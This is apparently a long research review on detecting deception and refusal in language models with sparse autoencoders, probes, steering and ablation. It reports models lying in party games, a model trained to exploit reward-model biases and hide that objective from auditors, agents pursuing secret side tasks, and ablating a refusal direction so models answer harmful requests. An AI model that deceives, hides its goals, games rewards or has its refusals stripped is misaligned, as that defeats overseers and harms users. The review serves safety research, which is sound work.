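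Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how a female cricket finds a male of her species by his song. Her tracheal tube is built to transmit the frequency of that song, and each burst of it sets off a turn and some movement towards the source. She reaches the male without planning a route or building a model of her surroundings. Some philosophers conclude that she needs no representations, but Spitzer argues that anything that picks up and uses information about its environment represents it in some way, and that in such cases the representation is tacit.

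Smith's main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. One of its networks estimates how good a position is, so researchers can read some of its chess knowledge there. But it also chooses moves by tree search, exploring many possible continuations and comparing how they turn out. If it prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave a better expected result, it may contain no representation of that reason. Smith also mentions bacteria, which behave as if they were trying to pass on as many of their genes as possible. Many separate behaviours together produce this effect, and nothing inside the bacteria represents the goal.

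Critics of this idea worry that it applies to too much. Planets move exactly as Kepler's laws describe, so they might also count as tacitly knowing the laws. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only when they are internal states that cause it, which rules out planets. Chandler instead requires that the behaviour have a function. Chess programs meet this requirement because designers built them to win, and crickets meet it because evolution shaped them, but a planet's orbit has no function. In a language model, the closest equivalent to behaviour with a function would be a tendency that training rewarded. By Chandler's standard, a harmful tendency that arose by accident would not count as a tacit desire, but an auditor would have just as much reason to look for it.

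### What an auditor could still read

Smith uses AlphaZero only to prove that tacit computation is possible, and says it would be fairly surprising to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. Smith and colleagues likewise call this mechanism not especially plausible for language models, but add that a model that reasoned in its activations rather than in text might come closer to it.

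Smith also concedes that some variable in AlphaZero presumably records which move it has chosen, even if nothing records why. A language model must have something similar that holds its choice before it produces text. For refusal, that variable might be almost all an auditor needs, because the auditor cares about the decision to refuse, and researchers have found a direction that seems to carry it. Deception is harder to detect this way because the same choice can be honest or deceptive. If a user asks whether a savings plan will work and the model answers yes, the variable behind the answer records "yes" whether or not the plan is sound. Whether the answer is deceptive depends on how it relates to what the model represents about the plan and to the model's reason for giving it.

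An auditor could catch some of this deception by also checking whether the model represents the plan as sound. Smith and colleagues note that a model might have a feature that responds to false statements whoever makes them, which would help detect lies. However, that feature would not catch a model that tells users what they want to hear without working out whether it is true.

Tacit knowledge can also be detected. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) adopts a stricter definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, on which a system tacitly knows a rule if it has no written-out version of the rule but has an internal structure that makes it behave as the rule describes. Finding the structure takes a lot of interpretive work, but researchers have done it. In one experiment Budding describes, they located a language model's association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris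 and changed it to Berlin. The model then wrote as though people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. This kind of test would also work on the chess program, which would leave its queen where it was without the preference for aggressive moves. Budding allows for a harder case, in which the structures that guide behaviour can't be described in human concepts even in principle.

Researchers could test these possibilities by giving a model a known tendency, such as talking up one company's products, and training larger and larger SAEs on its activations. If the strong hypothesis is true, a feature for the tendency should eventually appear, and ablating it should end the tendency in every setting. If the tendency is tacit, larger SAEs should keep finding new features without finding that one, and ablating the features that matter in one setting should leave the tendency intact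 in others. Smith wrote in a 2024 discussion below the essay that the stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that a large or well-tuned enough SAE will settle on one true set of features. Smith knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models. Even if larger SAEs never found a feature for the tendency, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might be using a direction whose meaning people don't recognise.

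Smith's objection applies mainly to guarantees. Someone looking for examples of worrying behaviour can still make good use of the features that do exist.

### Descriptions of intentions and descriptions of mechanisms

Even if researchers found every feature in a model and understood how each one worked, they would still have to say which facts about the features amount to deception. An intentional description explains behaviour by beliefs and goals, as when a programmer says that a coding model is confused because it thinks the project uses a different tool. Such descriptions are often useful, since correcting the supposed belief in the prompt may well fix the problem. An algorithmic description explains the same behaviour by the computation, such as which features are active and what they do to later layers. Feature inventories are algorithmic, but strategic deception is intentional, because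 it involves acting in order to give someone a false belief.

In the simplest case, a single variable would track a model's intention, as the refusal direction seems to. Some kinds of deception quite possibly work this way too. But the refusal example shows only that such a variable can exist, not that every state an auditor cares about has one.

A second possibility is that deception breaks down into simpler states. To deceive someone strategically, a model probably needs to represent the situation, itself and what the other person believes, and to maintain a goal over time. If people are monitoring its reasoning, it also needs to hide its plan. Each of these might have its own variable, but most are also useful for honest work. A good tutor, for instance, has to keep track of what a student wrongly believes.

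The same intention could also arise from several mechanisms. Different ones might operate depending on how the user phrases a question, or some might act as backups, like the spare attention heads in GPT-2. In the worst case, the intention might have no description much shorter than the whole computation. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, is a standard example of a system that people generally can't predict without running it. But it contains gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, yet anyone who spots one can predict its path without following each cell. A tendency to deceive could similarly be stable and fairly predictable in a model's behaviour but absent from any list of its parts.

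These possibilities would produce different results in experiments on a model that deceives people in several settings:

| Link between intention and mechanism | Removing parts of the model | Probing its activations |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | Removing one direction stops the deception in every setting | A probe trained in one setting works in the others |
| Several simpler states | Removing any essential part stops the deception but also harms some honest abilities | Each part shows up in honest behaviour too, and only the combination predicts deception |
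| Several mechanisms for one intention | Removing one has little effect, and removing all of them has a large one | A probe trained on one kind of phrasing may miss another |
| No short description | The parts that matter keep changing from one setting to the next | Probes fail in new settings, though tests of behaviour may still find a pattern |

### Can a detector work without a theory?

A detector may be useful even without a complete account of how intentions arise from mechanisms. Smith and colleagues compare detection to interrogating people, which works, to the extent it does, because people are often stressed when they lie, even though they can lie without stress. A probe could likewise rely on a side effect of deception that its designers didn't understand.

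But the side effect has to be consistent, or the probe will fail outside its training examples. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary lookup table that stores a model's answers to every possible input. Some of the answers would look like strategic deception, but the table would store them the same way as the rest. Nobody could build such a table, because storing every answer from GPT-3, a model released in 2020, would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real models are much more likely to reuse the same machinery for different answers. In 2025, the team also thought that deception had a consistent sign outside models' activations, since models struggled to carry out complicated deceptive plans without writing them down in their reasoning.

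Smith and colleagues think the more immediate obstacle is that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance alone. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice reacts to a trigger, much as an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. By default, Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to rely on separate, specialised mechanisms. If so, a probe that catches the Alice model every time might still be unable to detect bluffing.

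One way to tell these cases apart is to change what the other party believes. A dog that whines at the door to go and play in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, a learned habit is the better explanation. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by telling it that the user can check the answer. The result is harder to interpret, because the new prompt may change what the model itself believes or lead it to play a different part.

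## Do features labelled "deception" respond when a model deceives?

Inventories contain many features with labels like "deception and betrayal". To test whether these features respond when the model itself deceives someone, researchers need lies they can identify with confidence. Games are convenient because researchers assign the model's role and can tell when it lies about it.

### A game that rewards lying

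In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players secretly belong to opposing parties, so that a small faction wins by getting its hidden leader elected president. They told each model that it was the leader and gave it an invented transcript of the first five rounds. In the sixth round, two other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches but include a statement that nobody enforces the ban. All 38 models lied at least once. All six models that played a version with snails and slugs instead of political factions also lied.

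This is poor evidence about how often models lie of their own accord, because the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, and the team ran as few as two trials on some models. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials. But the obvious lies the experiment produced are enough for testing features.

The team then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, for features with labels related to deception. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive on most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The features were also mostly inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its manager. DeLeeuw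 and colleagues give no counts or activation strengths, so it is hard to tell how often or how strongly the features activated.

They also steered more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using a dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire. Even with the deception features turned down to their minimum, Llama still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the dashboard worked for at least some concepts.

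The steering result may add little to the first one. Suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing, so if the deception features were as inactive in Llama as in Gemma, Llama would keep lying regardless of what those features represented. The team also tested nearly all the features one at a time, which would miss cases where several features each contribute weakly or where others compensate for the suppressed one.

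An appendix lists three exceptions that the main text leaves out. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but made the replies much less coherent. Amplifying a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie where it otherwise didn't. The formal declarations feature is an example of a feature with a harmless label that affects honesty, but the appendix doesn't report how often the effect occurred.

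### Do the labels describe the text or the model?

The only Gemma feature that responded reliably was about secrecy. The game's prompt also involves secrecy, since the roles are hidden and each player has "secret loyalties", so the feature may have been responding to the subject of the text, whether or not the model was lying.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, found labelled features with large effects, but the prompt in their task was itself about secrecy. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a random string of characters to keep secret, and a user then asked for it. They counted the reply as deceptive if the model kept the secret. Most people would call this following an instruction, since the model could refuse openly without causing any false belief.

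A transcoder is like an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what one component of a layer does to its input, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Lim and colleagues followed these connections from words such as "hidden" and "private" and noted features related to secrecy, concealment and negation. They kept the 112 features that, when steered, flipped the model's answer on at least one prompt. Ten of these each appeared in 55% to 95% of the 100 prompts, and the ten formed a connected cluster.

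Steering these ten features down made the model reveal the secret in every case where it would otherwise have kept it. Steering them up made it keep the secret in only 21% of the cases where it would have revealed it, and made it reveal the secret in half of the cases where it would have kept it. Amplifying features that simply controlled secrecy should not cause leaks, so steering this strong may be disrupting the model in other ways. Steering down also went well beyond ablation, because the team subtracted five times each feature's activation, pushing it far below zero.

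The ten features beat 100 groups of ten drawn at random from the other 102. But the steering multiplied each feature's existing activation, so it had no effect on inactive features. This alone gave the ten most common features an advantage.

Two of the ten, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", had far more outgoing connections than the rest. Steering this pair down made the model reveal the secret in 100% of cases, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 pairs among the other eight features. Steering it up made the model keep the secret in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7%. Lim and colleagues report that only this pair had a significant effect (p < 0.001) and present the effect as an interaction between features.

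The experiment doesn't show an interaction, meaning a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate ones. To test for one, the team would have had to steer each feature alone and compare the sum of their effects with the effect of steering both. Two features with large separate effects that simply add up would also beat 28 weaker pairs. The team left out the 16 pairs that combine one of the two main features with one of the other eight. The p-value also looks too small. A pair has a one in 29 chance, or about 3%, of ranking first by luck, so p < 0.001 must depend on a further assumption about how the other pairs' results are distributed.

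A second game gave more mixed results. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had language models play a text version of the video game of that name, in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being found out. They took features from Llama 3.3 70B that best separated answers given under instructions to be honest from answers given under instructions to be dishonest. They then measured how well each one told impostors from crewmates:

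| Label of the feature | AUC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

Some labelled features do respond, the first two strongly. Four of the ten listed features scored exactly 0.500, the score a feature would get if it were never active. The last feature in the table separates the groups quite well but in the wrong direction, as it was usually more active in crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond when someone analyses deception, as crewmates do when they discuss who is lying.

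The high scores are hard to interpret because the test compared players by role rather than by whether they lied. An impostor's prompt identifies it as an impostor and names the other one. A feature that responded to this instruction would score well even if the impostor never lied, and some impostors do tell the truth to gain trust. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their detectors might work for uninteresting reasons like this.

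When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso steered with the best features, the impostors either carried on as normal or, with stronger steering, began to hallucinate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later had more success with the same model and game. Steering only the impostors with an honesty vector raised the crewmates' win rate from about 49% to 80% with one method and 95% with another, with no measurable loss of ability. The win rate is an indirect measure, since an impostor might also lose by becoming reluctant to kill. But the result suggests that a single direction can change behaviour in this game, even though steering with the labelled features failed in the earlier experiment.

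### Did the model lie, or did it trade?

DeLeeuw and colleagues also looked for relevant features without using the labels. They built 149 prompts from the insider-trading scenario and sorted a Llama model's responses into three groups: those that executed a trade, those that found one but didn't execute it, and everything else, which they counted as refusals. They ranked SAE features by how much their average activity differed between the first group and the refusals. The top four had labels for quantity fields in structured data, securities market regulation, financial trading transactions and trade execution code. In plots of the features' activity, the two groups formed separate clusters. The team concluded that features taken together could reveal risky behaviour that the deception labels had missed.

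These features may separate the two groups because a response that places an order contains a quantity and some trading code, and a refusal usually doesn't. That would happen even if every trade were legal. The features could still be the harmless parts of a harmful tendency, but this explanation is simpler. The sorting also has nothing to do with lying, which in the original scenario came later, when the trader reported to its manager. A model could make an illegal trade and admit it, or make a legal trade and lie about the reason.

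Separating these explanations would take two more comparisons. The first is between legal and illegal trades. If the same features are equally active in both, they track trading. The second is between illegal trades that the model admits and illegal trades that it hides. Both groups would contain the same kind of trade, so a feature whose activity differed between them would be a much better candidate for a sign of concealment.

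There are further reasons for caution. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features will differ between the groups by chance, and the team used the same prompts to pick the top features and to display them. The four labels also come from an SAE for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, while the team sorted responses from the 70-billion-parameter version.

### A model trained to hide its objective

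The best evidence that searching features can help comes from a 2025 audit by Anthropic. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training in place of human raters, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. The tools included SAEs that Anthropic had trained on the model's own data, including invented documents about the flaws. This gave the SAEs an unusually good chance of learning relevant features.

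Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations, needless decimal places and encouragement to vote. They next trained it to exploit the biases, and then to resist attempts to make it confess. After this last stage, automated questioning almost never got the model to reveal its objective, even when the questioner already knew it.

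The team then used a standard SAE for the original Llama model. They summed each feature's activity on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in one of their training sets, and examined the 20 most active features. One of these, number 30277, was active on tokens where the model exploited a bias, including when it put a country's population in brackets, wrote pointless decimals or recommended films. These behaviours have little in common except the training that produced them, so a single feature can track a tendency that looks scattered in a model's replies.

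A search for alarming labels would probably have missed this feature. In the original Llama model it is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and sometimes on text about machine learning, so a label based on those passages would sound harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues found it by looking at which features were active in the suspect model, whose objective they already knew. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the objective. They report no ablation, so the feature may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

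A feature can help an auditor by suggesting what to test, even if it doesn't prove anything. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives an example in which an AI agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by checking the model's replies. The researchers also gave the agent the hidden-goal challenge that the human teams had faced, and report that their agents can uncover hidden goals. However, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which tools that read a model's internals failed to improve an auditing agent's results.

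Feature 30277 tracks the exploitation rather than the hiding. An independent researcher looked for signs of the hiding in the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Their training data includes 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. The researcher averaged the model's activations over each reply, passed the average through the SAE and compared all 65,536 features between the two kinds of reply. After a strict correction for testing so many features, 43 were reliably more active in the concealing replies. Two of these don't sound dangerous, since one responded to stock phrases in which an AI describes how it was designed and the other to praise for the question followed by a change of subject.

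The researcher also ran the same replies through the original Llama model, which has no hidden objective. Any difference that appears there must come from the wording of the replies:

| Feature | Difference in the trained model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 (AI describing itself) | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 (praise, then a change of subject) | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
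| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Feature 57634, which was not one of the 43, separates the replies better in the original model than in the trained one, so it probably reflects how evasive answers read. About half of the difference for the praise feature has the same source. Feature 33404 is a better candidate for something that training added. *When are concealment features learned* follows these features through training and reports that 33404 already differed strongly after the first stage, when the model had read about the biases but had not yet been trained to hide them. The two features for deflecting questions became important only in the final stage, which trained the model to resist questioning.

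The statistics need more work. The original analysis is described as using paired tests, which compare the two replies to the same prompt, but its code treats the replies as unrelated. One of the features it lists as passing the correction has a p-value of about 4.5 in a million, above the threshold of 0.76 in a million. The analysis didn't steer or ablate the 43 features, so it can't show whether any of them help the model conceal its objective.

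### How well can probes detect lies?

A probe can pool many signals, each too weak to be useful alone, so it might detect lies that no labelled feature responds to. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. They used Gemma-2-27B and an SAE with 131,072 features, and trained their probes on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. For comparison, they also trained a probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, after asking the model whether its last reply had been deceptive. The AUCs were:

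| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies: raw | Trained on other lies: features | Trained on the same kind: raw | Trained on the same kind: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing someone of a false claim about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding the user's gender, which it knows | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
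| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE features did about as well as the raw activations throughout, so decomposing the activations neither lost much of the signal nor made it easier to find. Whether the probe had been trained on the same kind of lie mattered much more. In the last row, the probes trained on other lies did worse than chance, so they tended to rate the honest replies as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. Moustafa and colleagues attribute part of this to the gap between their training examples and the test sets. They tested SAE features at only one layer of one model.

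Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found better transfer. They trained probes on the activations of Microsoft's Phi-4, using pairs of honest and dishonest texts from outside the game, and tested them on the game. Measured against labels from another language model, the probes reached an AUC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. But probes trained on intentional dishonesty did not work on a set of correct and incorrect quiz answers. They suggest that a model reading a wrong answer isn't trying to be dishonest, so the probes have nothing to detect.

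A probe with a high AUC can also miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the cases, and with one that allowed 1%, it caught 18.9%. Suppose that one run in a thousand contains a falsehood and that each run has one turn. At the 2% threshold, the probe would raise about 35 false alarms for every real case it caught. *AgentDecept* also replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. The probe must therefore have responded to something a reader could notice in the text, not to anything inside Gemini.

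Hollinsworth and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation FAR.AI, avoid some of these problems by using a narrower target and far more data. Their probes are meant to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes are false, so they don't cover deception by true but misleading statements. The team built a dataset called FIBS, in which earlier text usually makes it clear whether a statement is false, and trained the probes on 152,980 of its 163,016 transcripts. The most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens and several layers at once.

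They tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary computing task and, in some runs, a secret side task. After each step, they inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no" answers. On one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. The gap was wider at strict thresholds. With false alarms on 1% of steps, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model.

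An agent's actions in that test can look suspicious, so the transcript often gives clues to deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one version and honest from another, so the words alone don't show whether the model is lying. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for a version trained to do badly at maths. That last result may not be a failure of the probe, because further tests suggested that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal. Once the context included an example of its own bad maths, the AUC rose to 0.93.

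A much simpler method did about as well on these models, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The team asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities that it would admit or deny lying. So in this case, the probe may not have detected much beyond what those probabilities already showed.

One version of the model recommends Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, to people asking about computing hardware, but only if the system prompt describes them as enterprise customers. When an enterprise customer asked about hidden goals, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When a free customer asked, it caught only 2% of the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in a sense "believe" it has no such goal when it is serving free customers. An auditor who posed as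 a free customer would therefore get a clean result from a model that would still mislead enterprise customers.

### Three readings of a silent feature

When a model lies and its "deception" features stay silent, there are at least three possible explanations.

A feature labelled "deception" may respond to stories about liars and not to the model's own lies. Another feature may respond whenever the model lies but have a label about something else, much as feature 30277 tracks the exploitation of biases but is usually active on technical text.

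Even if the model uses one direction when it lies, the SAE may not have learned a feature for it, just as SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet did not learn features for many of the London boroughs. Part or all of the signal would then be in the reconstruction error.

The tendency may be distributed across many features that each contribute a little, with no single direction that matters in every setting. DeLeeuw and colleagues mention both wrong labels and distributed computation as possible explanations for their results, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

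A fair test would first check that the model is lying. To do this, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only questions to which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pushed it towards a different one. They sampled the same prompt up to 16 times to get both honest and dishonest replies to identical text, so differences in the prompt can't explain differences in the activations.

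With lies of this sort from several settings, researchers could take three steps. They could rank every feature by how well it separates lies from honest replies, ignoring the labels, and check the best ones on settings that they hadn't used for the ranking. They could train one probe on the raw activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction of them. And they could ablate the best features, first singly and then in growing groups, along with random groups of the same size for comparison. The three explanations predict different results:

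| Explanation | Best single feature | Probes | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Separates lies well in every setting | Both work | Removing that feature stops or greatly reduces the lying |
| Missing feature | Separates lies poorly | The one on raw activations works much better | Removing the probe's direction reduces the lying, but removing any single feature does little |
| Distributed tendency | Separates lies poorly, or only in some settings | Both work about equally well, but may fail in new settings | The lying falls gradually as more features go |

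The last two rows can be hard to tell apart, because an SAE might split a direction that the model uses as a unit into many features, making a missing feature look like a distributed tendency. Training a different or larger SAE on the same activations might produce the missing feature. Removing the probe's direction would also help distinguish the two cases. If this stops the lying in settings that weren't in the probe's training data, the model probably uses one direction, however many features the SAE divides it into.

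Backup features could make a mere labelling problem look like one of the other two, which is why the ablations need to include groups.

None of the experiments above took all these steps, but some took one or two. Moustafa and colleagues' comparison of SAE features with raw activations is evidence against missing features as the explanation, at least in Gemma-2-27B, because the features kept most of what a probe could use. They also tried a probe that repeatedly finds a direction for deception, removes it and looks for another. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, this scored about the same as an ordinary probe, and they think the signal is partly spread over many directions. The honesty vector in the game with impostors is evidence against a spread-out signal, since that single direction had a large effect.

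*Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a very small model. Each of ten cycles removed up to 50 of the SAE features most active on false statements, then trained the model on false statements again. The features' activity dropped after each removal and recovered with the training. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko takes this as evidence that deception is distributed and entangled with general language ability.

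The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. Training a model on false statements would probably bring back whatever produces them, whether it was in one place or many. Kapelko's score also measured how active the features were, not whether the model lied. He acknowledges that he didn't remove random features for comparison, so removing any 50 features and retraining on a narrow set of text might have damaged the model's language in the same way.

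The explanations may also each apply to different lies told by the same model. Moustafa and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary fabrications ranked denials of hazardous knowledge the wrong way round, which would be surprising if both kinds of lie relied on the same direction. An auditor would therefore have to run the test separately for each kind of lie, and finding a feature for one kind would be little evidence about the others.

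## Is refusal carried by one direction or by many features?

Refusals are much easier to label than lies. A chat model that declines a harmful request usually does so in its first few words, and researchers can recognise a refusal without knowing what the model believes. They have therefore been able to study refusal in more detail than deception. In 2024, researchers found a single direction that seemed to control refusal. Later studies have traced refusal directions to hundreds of features and found other directions that control refusal about as well.

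### The 2024 finding

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that controlled refusal. Ablating it made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise have declined, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

The direction comes from a method called difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

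r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual requests, such as whether they mention chemistry or banking. Subtracting the averages leaves the consistent differences between the two sets. These include both the model's readiness to refuse and the fact that one set is about harmful things, and subtraction can't separate the two.

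Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead trained each direction to control refusal and leave other behaviour alone. They compared the side effects on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers. Ablating the averaged direction lowered the scores of seven models by 3 to 8 points, while ablating the trained direction lowered them by 2 to 4, so the averaged direction evidently carried something besides refusal.

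### Breaking a refusal direction into features

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used an SAE to break down a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The model was refusing to answer factual questions about recent events, and nearly all of its refusals began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei found that the direction was made up of features for hedging, official-sounding language, politeness, apology, the first person and the opening word "as".

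Adding the "as" feature alone made the model start with refusal words on all 30 questions it had previously answered wrongly. Only about a third of those replies went on to refuse, and the rest answered the question. Kazei got the same proportion by writing the opening words for the model without changing its activations, so in this model the direction seems to work by determining the first word. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but steering with it never made the model open with an apology.

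Kazei ran the full steering test only on the "as" feature, so the evidence about the other features is mostly correlational. The SAE also accounted for only about half of the variation in the activations.

Refusing for lack of knowledge may not work like refusing a harmful request. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two with 213 sets of closely matched prompts. For example, two requests for a phone number might differ only in whether the person is fictional or real. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. (The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.) A classifier trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge, but one trained on refusals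 for lack of knowledge was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Kazei's result may therefore apply to part of safety refusal, but probably not to all of it.

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ranked Gemma-2-9B's SAE features by how closely each aligned with the refusal direction for harmful requests, then ablated them. They measured the share of previously refused requests that now got a harmful and coherent reply. No single feature raised this share by more than 0.04, and the average effect of the top-ranked features was under 0.002. Ablating 800 together raised it to about 0.16. Ablating 1,600 random features raised it to only 0.015, so the choice of features mattered. With 3,200 features ablated, most replies were incoherent. Luo and colleagues conclude that control over refusal is spread across roughly 800 features, with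 no dominant one.

They first compared these ablations with steering along the refusal direction at every layer, and the features seemed to have more effect for the same total change to the activations. But that comparison spread the direction's change over many layers and concentrated the features' change in one. When they steered along the direction at the same layer as the features, the direction did better at every matched strength, scoring 0.50 to the features' 0.21 at the largest. They ran this fairer comparison only on Gemma-2-9B. In two other models, the features have a large advantage over steering along the direction at every layer, but nobody knows whether that advantage would hold in a same-layer comparison.

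### Why a sum can do what no part does

The results from Gemma-2-9B look contradictory, since one direction has a large effect and no feature does. The SAE equation resolves this. An SAE writes each activation as x = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ + error. If researchers average this over the harmful requests, average it over the harmless ones and subtract, the baseline b cancels:

r = Σ (āᵢ on harmful requests − āᵢ on harmless requests) dᵢ + (difference in average error)

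Here āᵢ is the average strength of feature i. A difference-of-means direction is a weighted sum of feature directions, plus whatever the SAE missed. Each weight is how much more active that feature is on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Refusal can be carried by both one direction and many features, because these descriptions correspond to the two sides of the equation.

The equation would also hold for texts about football and texts about cooking, so it isn't evidence about refusal in particular. The 2024 discovery was that altering this sum changes the model's behavior.

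Suppose that 100 features, at right angles to each other, are each inactive on harmless requests and have a strength of 0.1 on harmful ones. Then r, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, has a length of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, and each feature has a cosine of only 0.1 with it. Ablating one feature lowers the activation's strength along r by 0.01, or 1%, while ablating r removes all of it. If the model refuses whenever the strength is above 0.5, it would still refuse after an auditor ablated any 49 of the features.

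Ablating features can be an inefficient way to change a behaviour. With the same numbers, ablating 25 features changes the activation by √25 × 0.1 = 0.5 but lowers its strength along r by only 0.25. Subtracting r directly, with a change of the same size, lowers it by 0.5. The rest of the change from ablating features affects whatever else those features represent. Ablating real features will probably be even less efficient, because they are also active on harmless text.

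Luo and colleagues checked whether their features could express the refusal direction. The best combination of the 400 top-ranked features could rebuild 0.68 of its length, and the best combination of the top 1,600 could rebuild 0.84. Because Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, even 400 random directions would be expected to rebuild about 0.33 of any direction's length, and 1,600 about 0.67. The top 400 features are therefore clearly related to refusal, but the next 1,200 add little beyond what random directions would.

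Refusal could also involve both one direction and many features if the features activate the direction rather than make it up. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes previous work tracing features in earlier layers that activate the refusal direction in later layers.

### Features that switch on when others are gone

The example above assumes that removing some features leaves the others unchanged, but in a real model the others may change in response. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of SAE features that refusal depended on, and found 110 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect.

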